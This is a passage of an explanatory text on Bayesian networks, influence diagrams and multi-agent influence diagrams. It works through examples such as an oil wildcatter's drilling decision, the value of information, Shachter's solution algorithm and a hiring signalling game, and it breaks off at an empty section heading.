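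Suppose the season affects both the outside temperature and whether the air conditioning is on. In the full graph, the path season → outside → inside is open even when we know the state of the air conditioning. In the context "on", the test deletes the arrow from outside to inside. The other path is blocked because it runs through the air conditioning, which is observed, so the season and the inside temperature are independent in this context. In the context "off", the path through the outside temperature stays open.

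Combining contexts can also reveal an ordinary independence that d-separation misses. If we know the inside temperature and the state of the air conditioning, the inside temperature is an observed collider between the outside temperature and the thermostat setting, so the path between them is open under d-separation. But in each state of the air conditioning, one of the two has no effect on the inside temperature, so they are independent given what we know.

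A tree cannot always show when a variable makes no difference. Suppose a safe opens only if someone turns two keys. If either key has not been turned, the other makes no difference. A tree has to split on one key first, say the first key, so that key appears on every branch. The tree test therefore does not detect that the first key makes no difference when the second has not been turned.

Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013), in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs*, avoid this problem by labelling each arrow with the contexts in which it has no effect, which also makes the independences visible in the graph. In one of their examples, workers, visitors and spies approach a building. Spies always wear badges and visitors never do, but female workers wear them more often than male workers. The label "spy, visitor" on the arrow from gender to badge shows that gender affects badge-wearing only among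 workers, and it reduces the number of parameters from 11 to 9.

Boutilier and colleagues present their test as complete, meaning that it finds every independence that follows from the arrows and the list of idle ones. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2020), in *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations*, describe it as only a sufficient condition that misses many important independences. A simple case supports them. Suppose a sensor sends a signal to a relay, which passes it to a recorder. The first connection is off by day and the second is off by night, so no signal ever reaches the recorder. If the sensor's readings do not depend on the time of day, the sensor and the recorder are independent. But each arrow is active for part of the day, so unless we fix the time, the test deletes neither arrow and finds an open path.

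Considering day and night separately solves this example, and Tikka and colleagues build such reasoning into their search procedure. But the number of cases can grow exponentially. Checking whether an arbitrary context-specific independence follows is coNP-hard, unlike checking ordinary d-separation, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP.

The context that makes an arrow idle need not include a parent. Suppose a lamp lights up only when the air conditioning is on. If we see the lamp lit, the arrow from the outside temperature to the inside temperature is idle, even though the lamp is not a parent of the inside temperature. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) uses a broader definition of an idle arrow, which covers contexts like this one that rule out some values of the parents.

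### Feedback and time

The graph also cannot contain cycles. Poole and Zhang's definition of a network requires each variable's parents to come before it in a fixed order, so two variables cannot be each other's parents.

Allowing cycles would break the factorisation. Suppose A and B are binary variables and each always copies the other. Multiplying their two tables gives 1 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so the products sum to 2 instead of 1. Many distributions are compatible with these tables, because nothing determines how often the shared value is 1. If A copies B but B always takes the opposite value to A, the product is zero everywhere and no distribution fits. An acyclic graph prevents both problems, since any set of tables then defines exactly one joint distribution.

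Yet real systems are full of feedback. A cold room makes a thermostat turn on the heating, and the heating warms the room. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate copy for each moment:

- temperature now → heating now
- temperature now → temperature next
- heating now → temperature next

Arrows between moments only point forward in time, so no route along the arrows can return to its starting point. Such a network is called a dynamic Bayesian network. If the same rules apply at every step and each variable has two values, the network for the room has one number for the initial temperature, two for the heating and four for the next temperature, or seven in all, however long the process runs.

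The graph still grows with the number of steps, however, so one day in one-minute steps needs 1,440 copies of each variable. The modeler must also choose the step length, and any feedback within a single step would still form a cycle. The seven numbers are enough only if the present contains everything relevant about the past. If the heater responds to the temperature from five minutes ago, the network needs arrows across several steps and larger tables.

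Unrolling can also lose structure that a static graph would show. In the infection example, suppose each person's status depends on the previous day's statuses of that person and the two people they meet. The daily copies form a valid Bayesian network but do not reproduce the ring. Ben's and Dan's statuses yesterday affect both Ana's and Cleo's today, so conditioning on Ben's and Dan's statuses today does not d-separate Ana's from Cleo's.

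Two players' best policies can depend on each other even when the game's diagram is acyclic, because the ban on cycles applies only to the variables in the graph.

### No choices and no preferences

Every node in a Bayesian network is a random variable, including those that describe what people do. In the house, the table for the air conditioning gives the probability that it is on in each season. The table predicts the household's behaviour, but it does not show that the household can choose whether to run the air conditioning, or what the household knows when choosing.

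The network also cannot represent the household's preferences. It can give the probability that the house will be cool, but not how much the household values a cool house compared with a lower electricity bill. Two households with the same probabilities and opposite preferences would have the same network, even though one should turn the air conditioning on and the other should leave it off.

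## How an influence diagram adds decisions and utilities

An influence diagram includes two things that the network for the house lacked: the decision maker's choices and preferences.

According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, decision analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. Events in the region could unfold in too many ways for a conventional decision tree. The analysts originally wanted smaller trees that required fewer probabilities, but found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policymakers talk to one another.

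Ronald Howard and James Matheson described the method in a 1981 technical report. Horvitz recalls in *From the Guest Editor* (2005) that readers had to track down the report until the journal *Decision Analysis* published it in 2005.

At first, influence diagrams were only a way to describe problems. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, credits Scott Olmsted and Ross Shachter with the first methods for solving a diagram without converting it to a decision tree. *Influence Diagrams*, a short historical note, argues that the original diagrams had little effect on research into automated reasoning because they lacked a formal basis for encoding independences and calculating efficiently. Bayesian networks had that basis from the start and became the focus of that research instead.

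### Three kinds of node

Influence diagrams, which some authors call decision networks, have three types of node. The meaning of an arrow depends on the type of node it points to:

- **Chance nodes** are random variables, as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a chance node means that its probabilities depend on the parent.
- **Decision nodes** are choices. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, so the decision maker knows the parent's value when choosing.
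- **Utility nodes** are the things the decision maker cares about. An arrow into a utility node means that the utility is a function of the parent.

Diagrams usually show chance nodes as ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and utility nodes as diamonds. The modeler supplies probabilities for the chance nodes and a function for each utility node, but only a list of options for each decision node.

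A standard example is the oil wildcatter, who drills exploratory wells. Suppose that a site has oil with probability 0.4. Drilling pays 100 if there is oil and −50 if there is none, and not drilling pays 0. Before she decides, the wildcatter sees the result of a free seismic test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is oil. The arrows are:

- oil → test result
- test result → drill
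- oil → profit
- drill → profit

The numbers attached to the arrow from oil to the test result give the test's accuracy. The arrow from the test result to the decision has no numbers and means that the wildcatter sees the result before she decides, not that she will act on it. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading such arrows as showing what a decision "depends upon". A good decision depends on everything in the diagram, including the payoffs and the probability of oil.

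A missing arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the decision maker does not know the variable's value when she chooses, not that the two are independent. The wildcatter does not know whether there is oil, so there is no arrow from oil to her decision, even though her choice may be correlated with the presence of oil. *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making* (2013) adds that a decision's descendants cannot be among its parents, since nobody can observe the consequences of a choice before making it.

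### How a policy turns the diagram into a Bayesian network

A decision rule gives the probability of each option for every combination of values that the decision maker might observe. This is exactly the form of a conditional probability distribution. Once the wildcatter has a rule for every decision, every node has a distribution given its parents, and the diagram is a Bayesian network. Her set of rules is a policy, written π. For the oil well, the joint distribution is

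P_π(oil, result, drill, profit) = P(oil) × P(result | oil) × π(drill | result) × P(profit | oil, drill)

The last factor is 1 for the profit that the payoffs dictate and 0 for any other. In general, as Hammond and colleagues write it, the joint distribution is the product of P(v | parents of v) over all chance and utility nodes, multiplied by the product of π(d | parents of d) over all decision nodes. The expected utility of the policy is then

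EU(π) = Σ P_π(x, d) × (U1 + ... + Um)

where x and d are the values of the chance and decision nodes, the sum covers every combination of them, and U1 to Um are the utility nodes. Solving the diagram means finding a policy that makes this number as large as possible.

Suppose the wildcatter drills only after a positive result. The calculation is:

| Oil? | Test result | Probability | Choice | Profit | Probability × profit |
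|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | 0.32 | Drill | 100 | 32 |
| Yes | Negative | 0.08 | Don't drill | 0 | 0 |
| No | Positive | 0.12 | Drill | −50 | −6 |
| No | Negative | 0.48 | Don't drill | 0 | 0 |

If she drills with probability a after a positive result and b after a negative one, her expected profit is 26a − 16b. The best policy is therefore to drill only after a positive result (a = 1, b = 0), which gives an expected profit of 26. Drilling regardless of the result gives 10, and drilling only after a negative result loses 16 on average.

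In any influence diagram with one decision maker, randomising cannot improve on the best pure policy, because the expected utility of a random mixture of policies is an average of their expected utilities. But randomising can help a player in games such as matching pennies.

Once the policy is fixed, observing the choice can provide information about other variables, just as observing any other variable can. If the wildcatter follows the best policy, a neighbour who sees her drilling can infer a probability of oil of 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%. If she drilled regardless of the result, the neighbour's probability would stay at 40%. An influence diagram therefore describes a family of Bayesian networks, one for each policy, and a way to rank them.

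Software for Bayesian networks can also solve influence diagrams. *A method for using belief networks as influence diagrams* (2022) provides a mapping between belief networks (another name for Bayesian networks) and influence diagrams. For one decision, a simple way is to rescale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and treat them as probabilities of "success". For the oil well, success has probability 1 after finding oil, 0 after drilling a dry well and 1/3 after not drilling. Without the test, drilling succeeds with probability 0.4, which is more than 1/3, so the wildcatter should drill.

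### What information is worth

The following table compares three versions of the problem. They have the same probabilities and payoffs and differ only in the information link.

| What the wildcatter knows | Information link | Best rule | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this site | None | Always drill | 10 |
| The test result | Test result → drill | Drill after a positive result | 26 |
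| Whether there is oil | Oil → drill | Drill if there is oil | 40 |

The value of information is the best expected utility with the link minus the best expected utility without it. The test is worth 16. Perfect information about the oil is worth 30, so no test for oil can be worth more than that.

In a decision tree, each version would need a different layout. If the test result comes first, the tree needs the probability of oil given each result, but an expert is more likely to know how often the test is right. Shenoy considers this a major drawback of trees, because someone has to calculate the probabilities of oil given each result before drawing the tree.

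Free information can never make a single decision maker worse off, because she can ignore it. But information that cannot change her choice has no value. If the test is right with probability r, drilling only after a positive result is worth 70r − 30. For this to be better than always drilling, r must be above 4/7, or about 57%. A test that was right 55% of the time would be worthless to the wildcatter, because she would do better to drill even after a negative result.

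These values are also the most she should pay for the information if her utility is simply her profit. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that otherwise the difference in value between two diagrams only approximates this maximum price. A risk-averse person may value money differently after paying for the test, so finding the exact price requires subtracting it from every payoff and then comparing expected utilities.

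Some questions about the value of information can be answered only after the modeler changes the diagram. Suppose the cost of drilling is uncertain and is zero if the wildcatter does not drill. The cost is then a descendant of the decision, so an information link from the cost to the decision would create a cycle. Shachter adds a chance node for what the cost would be if the wildcatter drilled. Her choice does not affect this variable, so she can learn its value before deciding. A diagram is in canonical form if the modeler has separated out the uncertainty in this way for every variable that a decision affects.

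### Solving the diagram step by step

*Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, Shachter's original paper on the subject, gives an algorithm that solves the diagram directly. It removes nodes one by one until only a utility node remains, using four main operations:

- **Remove a barren node.** A chance or decision node with no children cannot affect the utility, so the algorithm deletes it, unless it is a chance node that someone has already observed.
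- **Reverse an arrow between chance nodes.** This is Bayes' theorem, which calculates the probability of the cause given the effect from the probability of the effect given the cause.
- **Average out a chance node.** If a chance node's only child is a utility node, the algorithm replaces the utility with its average over the chance node's values. The chance node's parents become parents of the utility node.
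- **Maximise over a decision.** If a decision's only child is a utility node and the decision maker knows all the utility node's other parents, the algorithm records the best option in each case and deletes the decision.

Suppose the oil diagram also has a node for a newspaper report about the well, with arrows from oil and from the decision to drill. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. The newspaper report has no children, so it is barren and can go.
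2. The wildcatter does not know whether there is oil, so the algorithm has to remove the oil node before it can choose a rule for drilling. But oil still has an arrow to the test result. Reversing it gives a probability of 0.44 for a positive result, after which the probability of oil is about 0.727. After a negative result it is 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.143.
3. Averaging out oil makes the expected profit of drilling about 59.1 after a positive result and −28.6 after a negative one. Not drilling is still worth 0.
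4. Maximising over the decision gives the rule "drill after a positive result". Profit now depends only on the result, and is worth 59.1 or 0.
5. Averaging out the test result gives 0.44 × 59.1, or 26.

The information links determine the order of averaging and maximising. Without any link, the test result is barren too, and the algorithm averages over oil before choosing. With perfect information, it chooses first and averages afterwards. The three cases are:

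- no information: max over drill of Σ over oil of P(oil) × profit = 10
- test result: Σ over results of max over drill of Σ over oil of P(oil, result) × profit = 26
- perfect information: Σ over oil of max over drill of P(oil) × profit = 40

*Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013) proves that removing barren nodes is safe and notes that a node is barren only relative to a particular question. If the wildcatter used an old newspaper report about the site to estimate the chance of oil, the report's node would no longer be barren.

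An arrow can be reversed only if there is no other directed path between its two nodes, since otherwise the reversal would create a cycle. Reversing an arrow can make the graph more complicated, because each node inherits the other's parents. For example, if the test result also depends on whether the seismic equipment is working, reversing the arrow from oil to the test result adds an arrow from the equipment to oil. This arrow is needed because, once the result is known, the state of the equipment gives further information about whether there is oil, even though it has no effect on the oil itself.

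Shenoy works through a longer example in which a physician sees whether a patient has a symptom before choosing a treatment. A disease makes a certain pathological state more likely, and this state makes the symptom more likely. The physician's utility depends on the treatment, the disease and the state. The algorithm reverses the arrow from disease to state and averages out the disease, then reverses the arrow from state to symptom and averages out the state. These are the resulting expected utilities:

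| | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 5.76 | 5.60 |
| No symptom | 4.42 | 8.98 |

The best policy is to treat only patients with the symptom, which gives an expected utility of 7.988. If the physician couldn't observe the symptom, the best policy would be to treat nobody, with an expected utility of about 7.940. Observing the symptom raises expected utility by only about 0.05 because it changes the decision in 31% of cases, and treatment is only slightly better in those. Shenoy counts 49 arithmetic operations for this method and 59 for the decision tree. This method needs fewer because it uses the independence of the disease and the symptom given the pathological state.

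### Observations that cannot matter

The graph can show that some observations are useless before anyone supplies a probability or a payoff. An information link from X to a decision D is unnecessary if D and its other parents d-separate X from every utility node that D can affect. X then provides no further information about those utilities.

For example, suppose the wildcatter sees both the test result and a clerk's summary of it. The result and her decision d-separate the summary from profit, so she can ignore the summary. She still has to consider the result, because the path from the result through oil to profit is open even when she knows the summary.

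The clerk's summary is useful if the decision maker cannot see the result, but it is never worth more than the result. If the clerk miscopies the result 10% of the time, the summary is right 74% of the time and worth 11.8, compared with 16 for the result. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses d-separation to find such rankings from the graph, and shows that variables closer to the utility node are generally worth more.

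One observation can also make another useful. Suppose the seismic equipment works with probability 0.6. The test is always right when the equipment works, and its result is a coin toss otherwise, so it is still right 80% of the time overall. Without the test result, knowing whether the equipment works has no value, because the result is a collider that blocks the path from equipment to oil. Observing the result opens this path. If the wildcatter knows both, she has perfect information when the equipment works and no information when it does not, so her expected profit is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28. This is 2 more than with the test result alone, so knowing whether the equipment works is now worth 2.

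With several decisions, one may have to apply the test for unnecessary links repeatedly. Suppose the wildcatter sees the test result in the morning, chooses what to write in her notebook, and decides in the afternoon whether to drill. If she remembers the result, she does not need the notebook, so the link from notebook to drilling can be removed. The notebook then has no effect on profit, so the link from the test result to the notebook can be removed too. That second link could not have been removed first, because the notebook still had a path to profit. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) credits this repeated removal to Lauritzen and Nilsson, and traces related d-separation tests to 1998.

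Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that the repeated test is complete for observations of chance nodes, meaning that if a link survives, the observation has positive value for some probabilities and utilities. For example, suppose a decision maker earns 1 for matching a fair coin and 0 otherwise. Seeing the coin before she chooses raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 1. The proof applies to diagrams in which a decision maker can find the best rule for each decision without knowing the rules she used for earlier ones, which is always possible if she forgets nothing.

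The test is not complete for observations of earlier decisions, so it can keep a link that has no value. Suppose a driver parks her car and later chooses where to look for it. The test keeps the link between the two decisions, but remembering where she parked has no value if she can plan to always park in the best spot.

A surviving link shows only that an observation might matter. The link from the seismic test that is right 55% of the time survives, for example, even though the test is worthless. Removing links can still save a lot of work, because the modeler may not need to collect the corresponding data. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter 2013, first published in 1998) gives an algorithm that finds the unnecessary observations in time proportional to the size of the graph. In one of its examples, a researcher designs an experiment to learn about an unknown state, then acts on the results and on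 historical data. If she could observe the state directly before acting, she could ignore the design, the results and the historical data when choosing the action.

### What the standard assumptions exclude

A standard influence diagram has one decision maker, and other people's choices can appear only as chance nodes. In an example from Shachter, a patient chooses a treatment after a screening test, and a health care provider decides whether to offer the test. The treatment is a decision node in the patient's diagram but a chance node in the provider's. The provider has to supply the probability of each treatment, because the provider's diagram doesn't include the patient's preferences and so can't be used to work out what the patient would choose.

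The decisions in an influence diagram have a fixed order. The diagram therefore can't represent a case where a doctor can run two tests in either order, unless the modeler redefines the decisions as "which test to run first" and "what to do next". Even a single optional test requires an artificial result, such as "not available", for when the doctor doesn't run it.

The decision maker is assumed to forget nothing, so each decision's parents include all earlier decisions and everything she knew when making them. This assumption excludes an organisation whose members make separate decisions without sharing what they know. Many authors leave out links that the assumption implies, so a missing arrow into a later decision does not necessarily mean that the decision maker lacks that information. Limited-memory influence diagrams drop the assumption and show every link.

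The total utility is **the sum of the utility nodes**. Suppose a company drills two wells and has a utility node for the profit from each. If two dry wells would bankrupt the company, at an additional cost of 200, the sum of the two profits leaves out this cost. The modeler can include it by adding a third utility node with both wells as parents. A single utility node with every relevant variable as a parent can express any utility function, so adding utilities restricts only how compact the diagram can be.

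The methods above also assume that the decision maker wants to maximise expected utility. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams*, show how to optimise other measures, such as the average utility in the worst 20% of cases. For the wildcatter who drills after a positive result, this average is −30, because she loses 50 in 12% of cases and breaks even in the other 8%. By this measure she should never drill. Terho and colleagues convert the diagram into a general optimisation problem because methods that remove nodes one by one generally work only for maximising expected utility.

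### Splitting utility along causal lines

Modelers often split utility into separate nodes simply for convenience. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a principle for deciding when a split is justified. He defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is already there:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

His principle is that once a variable's direct effects are known, its additional value should not depend on anything else except possibly its own causes. This mirrors the independence rule for Bayesian networks, with a variable's children in the role of its parents. Total utility then splits into one term for each variable given its children:

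u(X1, ..., Xn) = u(X1 | children of X1) + ... + u(Xn | children of Xn)

For the two wells, bankruptcy is a common effect, so the total utility is u(well A | bankruptcy) + u(well B | bankruptcy) + u(bankruptcy). Each term becomes a utility node, with arrows from the variable and its children. Variables that matter only for their effects don't need a utility node.

Vassend's main example is an antibiotic that can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, which is more likely in patients with a certain risk factor. Relief and the reaction both affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. If a doctor already knows whether the patient will have relief and a reaction, the risk factor should not affect the value of giving the drug. If researchers discover that the risk factor does not cause the reaction, it should not affect that value even when the doctor doesn't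 know whether the patient will have a reaction. The doctor then has to revise only the utility terms for variables whose children have changed.

Vassend proves that a version of d-separation with all the arrows reversed finds exactly the value independences that the principle guarantees. To show that it misses none, he takes the logarithm of a probability distribution on the reversed graph, which turns the product of conditional probabilities into a sum of utilities.

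The principle is a claim about how people should value things. Vassend derives it from several assumptions, including that an action's value should depend only on its effects. The principle also requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables. For example, the values of orange juice and a medicine may seem independent until someone learns that taking them together causes a side effect.

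This requirement makes the principle less restrictive than it looks. Someone who values a left shoe only together with the right one seems to violate it, since neither shoe causes the other, but adding "having a wearable pair" as a common effect removes the violation. The principle can therefore rule out a preference only if there is an independent reason to say which common effects exist. Medicine often provides such a reason, because experiments can test whether two drugs interact.

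## Influence diagrams with several decision makers

A modeler can reasonably treat other people's choices as chance nodes when those people will not react to the decision maker's policy. When they do react, the probabilities of their choices depend on the policy the modeler is trying to find.

The hiring game, in which the firm sees an applicant's education but not their temperament, shows the difficulty. The firm's payoffs are again 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard worker and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. For the worker, Hammond and colleagues assign a payoff of 5 to getting a job, and subtract 1 if a hard worker goes to university or 2 if a lazy worker does. We assume that 20% of workers are hard-working.

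### Why an ordinary influence diagram fails

Suppose the firm draws its own influence diagram and makes education a chance node. According to its records, all hard workers went to university and no lazy ones did, so the best rule is to hire every graduate and nobody else. But once lazy workers learn of this rule, they all go to university, because each gains 5 − 2 = 3 by doing so. Only 20% of graduates now work hard. Hiring a graduate is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1 on average, while rejecting one is worth −0.2. If the firm updates its diagram and starts to reject graduates, workers no longer gain by going to university, and the new figures are wrong too.

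Adding the worker's utility to the same diagram does not help, because solving an ordinary influence diagram means maximising the sum of its utility nodes. Here the sum is highest, at 4, if nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm would get −1 from this policy but could get −0.2 by hiring nobody, so it has no reason to hire everyone.

In a Bayesian network, one can change the table for one variable without changing the others. Players in a game may respond to such a change by choosing differently. For example, if the share of hard workers rose to 50%, the firm would do better to hire everyone than to hire no one, and workers might stop going to university. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues argue that relabelling some variables of a causal model as decisions and utilities is not enough to describe strategic behaviour.

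### The multi-agent influence diagram

Koller and Milch define a multi-agent influence diagram as a directed acyclic graph with chance, decision and utility nodes, together with a set of agents. Each decision node and each utility node belongs to one agent, and utility nodes cannot have children. The modeler specifies probabilities and utilities as in an ordinary influence diagram.

An information link into a decision node means that the agent who makes that decision knows the parent's value, but other agents may not. All the agents share one set of probabilities for the chance nodes, which amounts to assuming a common prior.

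The diagram for the hiring game has five nodes and these arrows:

- temperament → university
- university → job offer
- temperament, university and job offer → worker's utility
- temperament and job offer → firm's utility

The diagram has no arrow from temperament to the job offer, because the firm cannot see whether an applicant works hard. It also has no arrow from university to the firm's utility, because the firm does not value education for its own sake. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) points out that in a game tree, one can discover this indifference only by comparing the payoffs at the ends of the branches.

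An agent can also make several decisions. In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's yard blocks her view of the ocean. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree looks sick before he decides whether to pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a tree doctor has come but not how healthy the tree is. The diagram has an information link from the tree's sickness to Bob's decision and another from Bob's decision to Alice's patio decision.

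### Policies and equilibrium

As with one decision maker, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network once every agent has a policy. In the hiring game, a policy profile π gives the distribution

P_π(temperament, university, offer) = P(temperament) × π(university | temperament) × π(offer | university)

where the worker chooses the second factor and the firm chooses the third. Each agent's expected utility counts only that agent's own utility nodes:

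EU_i(π) = Σ over agent i's utility nodes U of Σ over values of U's parents of U(parents) × P_π(parents)

A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π′_i,

EU_i(π) ≥ EU_i(π′_i, π_−i)

where π_−i stands for the policies of all the other agents.

If we fix every policy except the firm's, the worker's decision becomes a chance node and the diagram becomes an ordinary influence diagram for the firm. Under this definition, a profile is an equilibrium when each agent's policy is optimal in the ordinary diagram obtained by fixing the others' policies. The firm's mistake in the earlier example was to solve its own diagram without checking that the worker's policy was still optimal in the worker's diagram.

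Some conclusions hold whatever policies the players choose. Education d-separates temperament from the job offer, so among graduates, those who get an offer are no more likely to work hard than those who do not. As Hammond and colleagues note, one can see this in the graph without solving the game.

### Two equilibria of the hiring game

As in the earlier decision tree, hiring is better for the firm than rejecting when more than a third of the applicants in question work hard. At exactly one third, either choice gives the firm −1/3 per applicant.

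Suppose the firm hires a graduate with probability q and a non-graduate with probability r. University is then worth 5(q − r) to the worker, before subtracting its cost. Hard workers want to go if q − r is above 1/5, and lazy workers if it is above 2/5.

There is no equilibrium in which only hard workers go to university, because the firm would hire every graduate and reject everyone else, and lazy workers would then want to go too. There is also no equilibrium in which everybody goes. Only 20% of graduates would work hard, so the firm would reject every graduate and nobody would have a reason to go.

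If some lazy workers go and others do not, the rest of the equilibrium follows:

1. Lazy workers must be indifferent, so q − r = 2/5. This is above 1/5, so every hard worker goes.
2. Everyone who stays away is lazy, so the firm rejects all non-graduates and r = 0. Therefore q = 2/5.
3. The firm is willing to randomise only if exactly a third of graduates work hard. If a share s of lazy workers go, this means 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8s) = 1/3, so s = 1/2.

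The expected payoffs in this equilibrium are:

| Worker | Share of all workers | Chance of a job | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working graduate | 0.2 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lazy graduate | 0.4 | 2/5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Lazy non-graduate | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Each side randomises at a rate that makes the other indifferent between its options. If the firm hired slightly more graduates, every lazy worker would go to university. If slightly more lazy workers went, the firm would stop hiring graduates.

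In the other equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires nobody. Only 20% of the applicants without a degree work hard, which is below one third, so the firm rejects them. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates doesn't affect its own payoff. But hard workers stay away from university only if 5q − 1 is at most 0, so q, the probability that the firm hires a graduate, must be 1/5 or less. Any such rule gives an equilibrium with the same outcome, in which workers get 0 and the firm again gets −0.2.

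The game has no other equilibria. If some hard workers but no lazy ones went to university, the firm would hire every graduate and no one else, so lazy workers would go too.

### What the diagram leaves open

Both equilibria come from the same graph, probabilities and payoffs. In one, 60% of workers go to university and the firm hires 24% of all workers. In the other, no workers go to university and the firm hires nobody. The diagram defines the game but doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

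An ordinary influence diagram can also have several best policies, but they all have the same expected utility, and the decision maker can simply pick one. Equilibria can have different payoffs, and no player can choose one alone. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium in the hiring game when half of all workers are hard-working:

| Who goes to university | Graduates hired | Non-graduates hired | Worker's average payoff |
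|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Any share | All | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All | 4/5 | 4 |
| Everybody | All | At most 3/5 | 3.5 |

When nobody or everybody goes to university, the figure for the absent group describes how the firm plans to treat applicants it never sees. The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 in all three cases, so only the worker's payoff depends on which one occurs.

A question about a game may therefore have several answers. If we observe that a worker went to university, that worker's expected payoff is either 3.5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium. We exclude the equilibrium in which nobody goes, because it contradicts the observation. Hammond and colleagues treat the whole set {3.5, 4} as the answer. We can also report the highest or lowest value, or ask whether a statement is true in every equilibrium. To get a single number, we need a further assumption, such as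 a probability for each equilibrium.

Game theorists also use stricter definitions to exclude implausible equilibria. One of these, trembling-hand perfection, accounts for players sometimes choosing an option by mistake, and Hammond and colleagues extend it to multi-agent influence diagrams. A policy profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games where every option has some small minimum probability, as those minimums shrink to zero.

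With 20% hard workers, this test does not exclude the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. If hard and lazy workers go by mistake equally often, only 20% of the accidental graduates work hard, and the firm is right to reject them. The equilibrium would fail if the firm instead took an unexpected graduate to be hard-working and hired them. The firm might reason this way because hard workers would gain from going if the chance of a job were above 1/5, while lazy workers would need a chance above 2/5. But the diagram does not include any assumption about how the firm explains unexpected graduates.

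The choice between equilibria can matter far more than it does here. In the deterrence game from Vonk and colleagues, the adversary does not know whether the defender's threat to retaliate is a bluff. The payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first:

| | Attack | Don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate if attacked | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Bluff | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player randomises, there are two equilibria. In one, the defender is ready to retaliate and the adversary holds back. In the other, the defender is bluffing and the adversary attacks. If each player follows the equilibrium it prefers, the adversary attacks, the defender retaliates, and both lose 1,000. The diagram has an arrow from each decision to both players' utilities and no arrow between the decisions, so the graph gives no basis for choosing between the equilibria.

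With an information link from the defender's decision to the adversary's, the adversary would see the decision and attack only if the defender was bluffing. A defender who foresaw this would prepare to retaliate, and the adversary would get −1. Without the link, the adversary gets 1 in the equilibrium where it attacks. Free information can therefore hurt a player in a game if the other players know the player has it and respond, although it cannot hurt a single decision maker.

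### From diagram to game tree

Koller and Milch give a procedure for converting any multi-agent influence diagram into a game tree:

1. List every decision and every chance variable that some player observes before a decision.
2. Put these variables in an order in which each one comes after its ancestors in the diagram.
3. Draw a tree that splits on each variable in turn, so that every path has the same sequence of splits.
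4. Put two nodes for the same decision into one information set if the paths to them agree on everything the player observes at that decision.
5. Label each chance branch with its probability given the path so far.
6. At the end of each path, write each player's expected utility given that path.

For the hiring game, the order is temperament, university, then job offer, which gives the tree with eight paths described earlier. For example, the path for a hard-working graduate with a job ends in payoffs of 4 to the worker and 3 to the firm. Step 4 gives the firm two information sets, because university is the only parent of the job offer.

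The game tree can omit chance variables that nobody observes. In the story of Alice and Bob, everyone makes their decisions before seeing whether the tree dies, so the game tree splits only on the poisoning, the sickness, the doctor and the patio. With two values for each, it has 16 ends instead of 32. The payoffs at each end are averages over whether the tree dies. For the oil wildcatter, the same procedure gives a game tree that starts with a 44% chance of a positive test result and has no branches for oil. Drilling after a positive result has a payoff of 59.1, the same average that Shachter's algorithm calculated.

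Calculating the chance probabilities may require Bayes' theorem, but it does not require the players' policies. The path already specifies the choice made at each earlier decision and everything the player knew when making it, and later decisions cannot affect the chance variable.

An influence diagram can correspond to more than one game tree. In the deterrence game, neither decision is an ancestor of the other, so either player can come first in the tree. The player who comes second then has two nodes in one information set.

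### From game tree to diagram

The reverse conversion needs information that the tree does not contain. Someone who knows the hiring story can see that the firm's two information sets concern the same job offer, but the tree would look the same if they were unrelated decisions. Hammond and colleagues therefore ask the modeler to group the nodes that stand for the same variable. All nodes in a group must have the same number of branches, no path may pass through a group twice, and all paths to a group must pass through the same other groups first.

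Given the groups, their procedure works as follows:

1. Turn each group into one variable, and draw an arrow to it from every variable that comes earlier in the tree.
2. For each decision, delete the arrows from variables whose values the player does not know at that point.
3. Replace the payoffs at the ends of the tree with a utility node for each player.
4. Fill in the probabilities and utilities from the tree.

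If the modeler doesn't group the information sets, each one can become its own decision node. The hiring diagram would then have separate decisions for graduates and non-graduates, and only one would matter for any given worker.

Some combinations of values in the resulting diagram may not correspond to any path in the tree. For example, if a firm interviews only graduates, the tree has no branch for a non-graduate's interview, but the diagram's table needs an entry for one. The procedure fills such gaps with a null value for chance variables and zero for utilities. Policies that differ only in these impossible situations count as the same policy.

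### What the conversions preserve

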